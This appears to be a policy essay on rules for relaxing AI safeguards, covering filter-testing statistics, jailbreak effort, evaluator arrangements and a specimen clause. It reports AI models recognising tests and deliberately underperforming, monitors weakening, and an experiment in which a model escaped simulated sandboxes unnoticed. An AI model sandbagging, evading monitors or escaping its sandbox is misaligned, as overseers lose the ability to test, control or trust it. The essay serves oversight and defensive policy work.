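Suppose testers send 3,000 dangerous requests to a filter and it blocks them all. If the trials are independent and the filter's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at the usual 95% standard:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%.

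A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of trials, so 300 clean trials give a limit of about 1%.

Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high, because an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts against such a filter would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also assumes independent trials, but 3,000 requests rarely contain 3,000 separate ideas. Suppose the testers wrote 100 versions of each of 30 tricks, and for each trick either every version works or none does. They have then run only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, almost 100 times higher.

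Adaptive attackers, who learn from each refusal, are a bigger problem. Suppose a filter has a flaw that only one in a million of the testers' requests would reveal. Testers who send 3,000 requests have a 0.3% chance of finding it. But an attacker who works out the flaw can get past the filter almost every time, and can share the method online. Testing with more requests of the same kind can't put an upper limit on how often the filter will fail against someone who deliberately looks for different ones.

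A more informative measure is therefore how much work skilled attackers need to do. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, yet they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. A relaxation rule that required an unbreakable replacement would never permit relaxation, but a rule can reasonably require that the replacement take as much work to break as the old safeguard, and that the developer notice and repair a break quickly.

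### Models that recognise tests

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report based partly on 25 expert interviews, warns that advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic lists two related limitations in its August 2026 Risk Report: its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their covert abilities may be stronger than it believes.

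A reassuring test result can lose most of its value if dangerous models recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Suppose a test for dangerous capabilities clears 95% of harmless models and wrongly clears 10% of dangerous ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is harmless by 9.5. If half of the dangerous models deliberately do badly, the test clears 55% of dangerous models, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.7. Repeating the test won't help much if the same models recognise it again.

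Monitoring has a similar weakness, which matters because a developer might offer closer monitoring in place of a stricter safeguard. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

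In one experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computer environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. These figures overstate the everyday danger, since AISI tested a version with its safeguards off and excluded the many runs in which the model refused. But they show that a monitor that is good enough for one model may not be for the next, so approval to rely on a monitor should cover one named model and end when the developer replaces it.

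Before a developer relaxes a safeguard, testers can also examine versions of the model saved during training. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only the finished model miss dangers that arise earlier. If a model's score on a dangerous skill fell late in training while its related skills kept improving, the developer should suspect that the model is hiding the skill and leave the safeguard in place.

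### Steps that a developer can't undo

A developer can quickly restore a filter on a model that runs on its own computers, but can't recall weights it has published. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Relaxation | Time to restore the safeguard | What the developer can't recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A less sensitive filter on a hosted model | Minutes to hours | Answers the model has already given |
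| An exemption for a vetted user | Minutes | Answers that user has received |
| Weaker security around the weights | Days to months | Any copy that someone stole in the meantime |
| Publication of the weights | Never | Control over every copy |

An expiry date has no effect on published weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without filters, train it further and give it tools that don't exist yet. To justify publication, the developer would have to show that the model is safe under all those conditions for as long as copies exist. A clause for relaxing safeguards on hosted models should therefore not permit publishing the weights.

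Weakening the security around a model's weights is more like publishing them than like changing a filter. The developer can restore the old controls later, but that won't undo a theft that happened in the meantime. A filter change is reversible only if the developer keeps the old filter working and updates it along with the model. If engineers delete the old filter to save money, restoring it could take months instead of minutes.

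### Who could sign off

Version 3.4 already sets standards for outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Reviewers must understand how capability tests can mislead, have no financial interest in Anthropic, and not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their success. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers and can request a review of part of a report, which could cover a relaxed safeguard. But reviewers only comment on the report, within 30 days of receiving it, and a developer could have relaxed the safeguard months earlier.

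Evaluators who work inside the company could see the evidence earlier. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

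METR publishes its own conclusions, but Anthropic can redact confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. This arrangement is a poor basis for public debate, but it could work for signing off on a relaxed safety level, because the person signing has seen the redacted evidence.

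The arrangements at OpenAI are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access from early December. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and doesn't let Transluce publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will send its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

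Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly what limited its work. Apollo can't publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

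The short pilots are poorly suited to approving relaxations. An evaluator who leaves after six weeks can't supervise a two-month holding period or judge a renewal six months later. The announced terms cover access, redactions and publication, but not the power to refuse a relaxation, which a sign-off requires. METR's team at Anthropic is probably the closest to a workable model, but Anthropic would have to agree to give it that power.

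The evaluator shouldn't have to decide alone. It can judge whether the tests support the developer's claim, but a board committee or a body like the trust is better suited to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguard should stay in place unless both explicitly agree to relax it.

### A specimen clause

The following clause combines these parts. Its numbers are starting points for a drafter to adjust.

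> The developer may propose relaxing a safeguard on a hosted model if new tests put the model well below the relevant capability threshold, a replacement works as well, or outside defences now prevent the same harm. A rival's weaker safeguards do not count as a reason, and this rule does not permit the developer to publish weights or weaken their security. Capability tests must use the strongest elicitation available and include a version of the model without safety training. A replacement filter may miss at most one percentage point more dangerous requests than the old one, after allowing for sampling error at the 95% level, and skilled testers who adapt their attacks must need at least as long, on average, to break it. Tests of outside defences must target their weakest points. The evidence must meet this standard in two rounds of tests, at least 60 days apart, while the old safeguard remains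 in force. An outside evaluator with the unredacted evidence must confirm that it does, and a board committee must then accept the remaining risk. If either does not respond, that counts as refusal. Before the change, the developer publishes its reasons, the evaluator's opinion and the expiry date, leaving out only details that would help an attacker or that the law protects. The change applies to 1% of traffic for 14 days, then 10% for 30 days, then all traffic. It ends 180 days after it begins unless the developer submits new evidence and obtains both approvals again. The old safeguard returns automatically within 24 hours if the relaxation expires, a tester finds a general way around the new arrangement, or an upgrade to the model or its tools makes the evidence out of date. The developer keeps the old safeguard working and rehearses its return every three months. Once a year, the developer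 reviews whether each safeguard is still needed and publishes how many harmless requests it blocks.

The 180-day limit matches the interval in Anthropic's 2024 policy, which called for new tests after six months of improvements. The last paragraph addresses the opposite danger by requiring someone to ask about safeguards that the developer has never proposed relaxing.

### Applying the clause

Heron is a hypothetical hosted model with the same traffic and original filter as the earlier tuning example. Each week the filter blocks 10,000 of a million harmless requests and misses five of 100 dangerous ones. The developer proposes a replacement that should block only 2,000 harmless requests and miss no more than five dangerous ones.

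In the first round, testers send 3,000 independently written dangerous requests to each filter. The old filter misses 150 and the new one misses 156, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the new filter could be up to 1.1 points worse, so it fails the one-point test. The testers then double both samples, and the old filter misses 300 while the new one misses 312. The difference is still 0.2 points, but the larger samples lower the upper limit to 0.9, so the new filter passes.

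Five teams then attack each filter. They take an average of 40 hours to break the old one and 46 to break the new one, so the replacement meets the standard. The evaluator points out that five teams are too few for a precise comparison. If breaks occur at random at a steady rate, the new filter could still take up to about 60% less time to break than the old one. The developer agrees to use more teams in the second round.

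During the 60-day wait, the old filter blocks about 69,000 harmless requests that the new one would have allowed. If the new filter had a hidden flaw and missed ten dangerous requests a week instead of five, using it for those 60 days would have let through about 43 more dangerous requests. How much weight each number deserves depends on what someone could do with a dangerous answer, so the board committee has to judge the remaining risk.

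After the second round and both approvals, the new filter starts with 1% of traffic. Over 14 days it handles about 20,000 harmless requests and should block about 40 of them, where the old filter would have blocked 200. That difference is enough to confirm that the new filter wrongly blocks fewer requests. But only about two dangerous requests arrive in that period. The 30 days at 10% bring about 43, of which either filter would probably miss two. The rollout can therefore reveal software faults and user complaints, but almost all the evidence about safety has to come from the tests beforehand.

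On day 70, a tester finds a phrasing that gets past the new filter on almost any subject but doesn't work on the old one. The developer restores the old filter the same day, and harmless users get 8,000 more refusals a week while it repairs the new filter and restarts the procedure. The developer loses business every week until it finishes, so it has no reason to delay.

Suppose the developer also wants to remove Heron's filter altogether, because the model answered only 10% of difficult weapons questions correctly, below the 25% limit for relaxation. The evaluator repeats the test with 20 attempts at each question and a tool that recognises correct answers. If Heron has a one-in-ten chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, it solves 88% of them. That is above the limit, so the evaluator refuses to sign and the filter stays.
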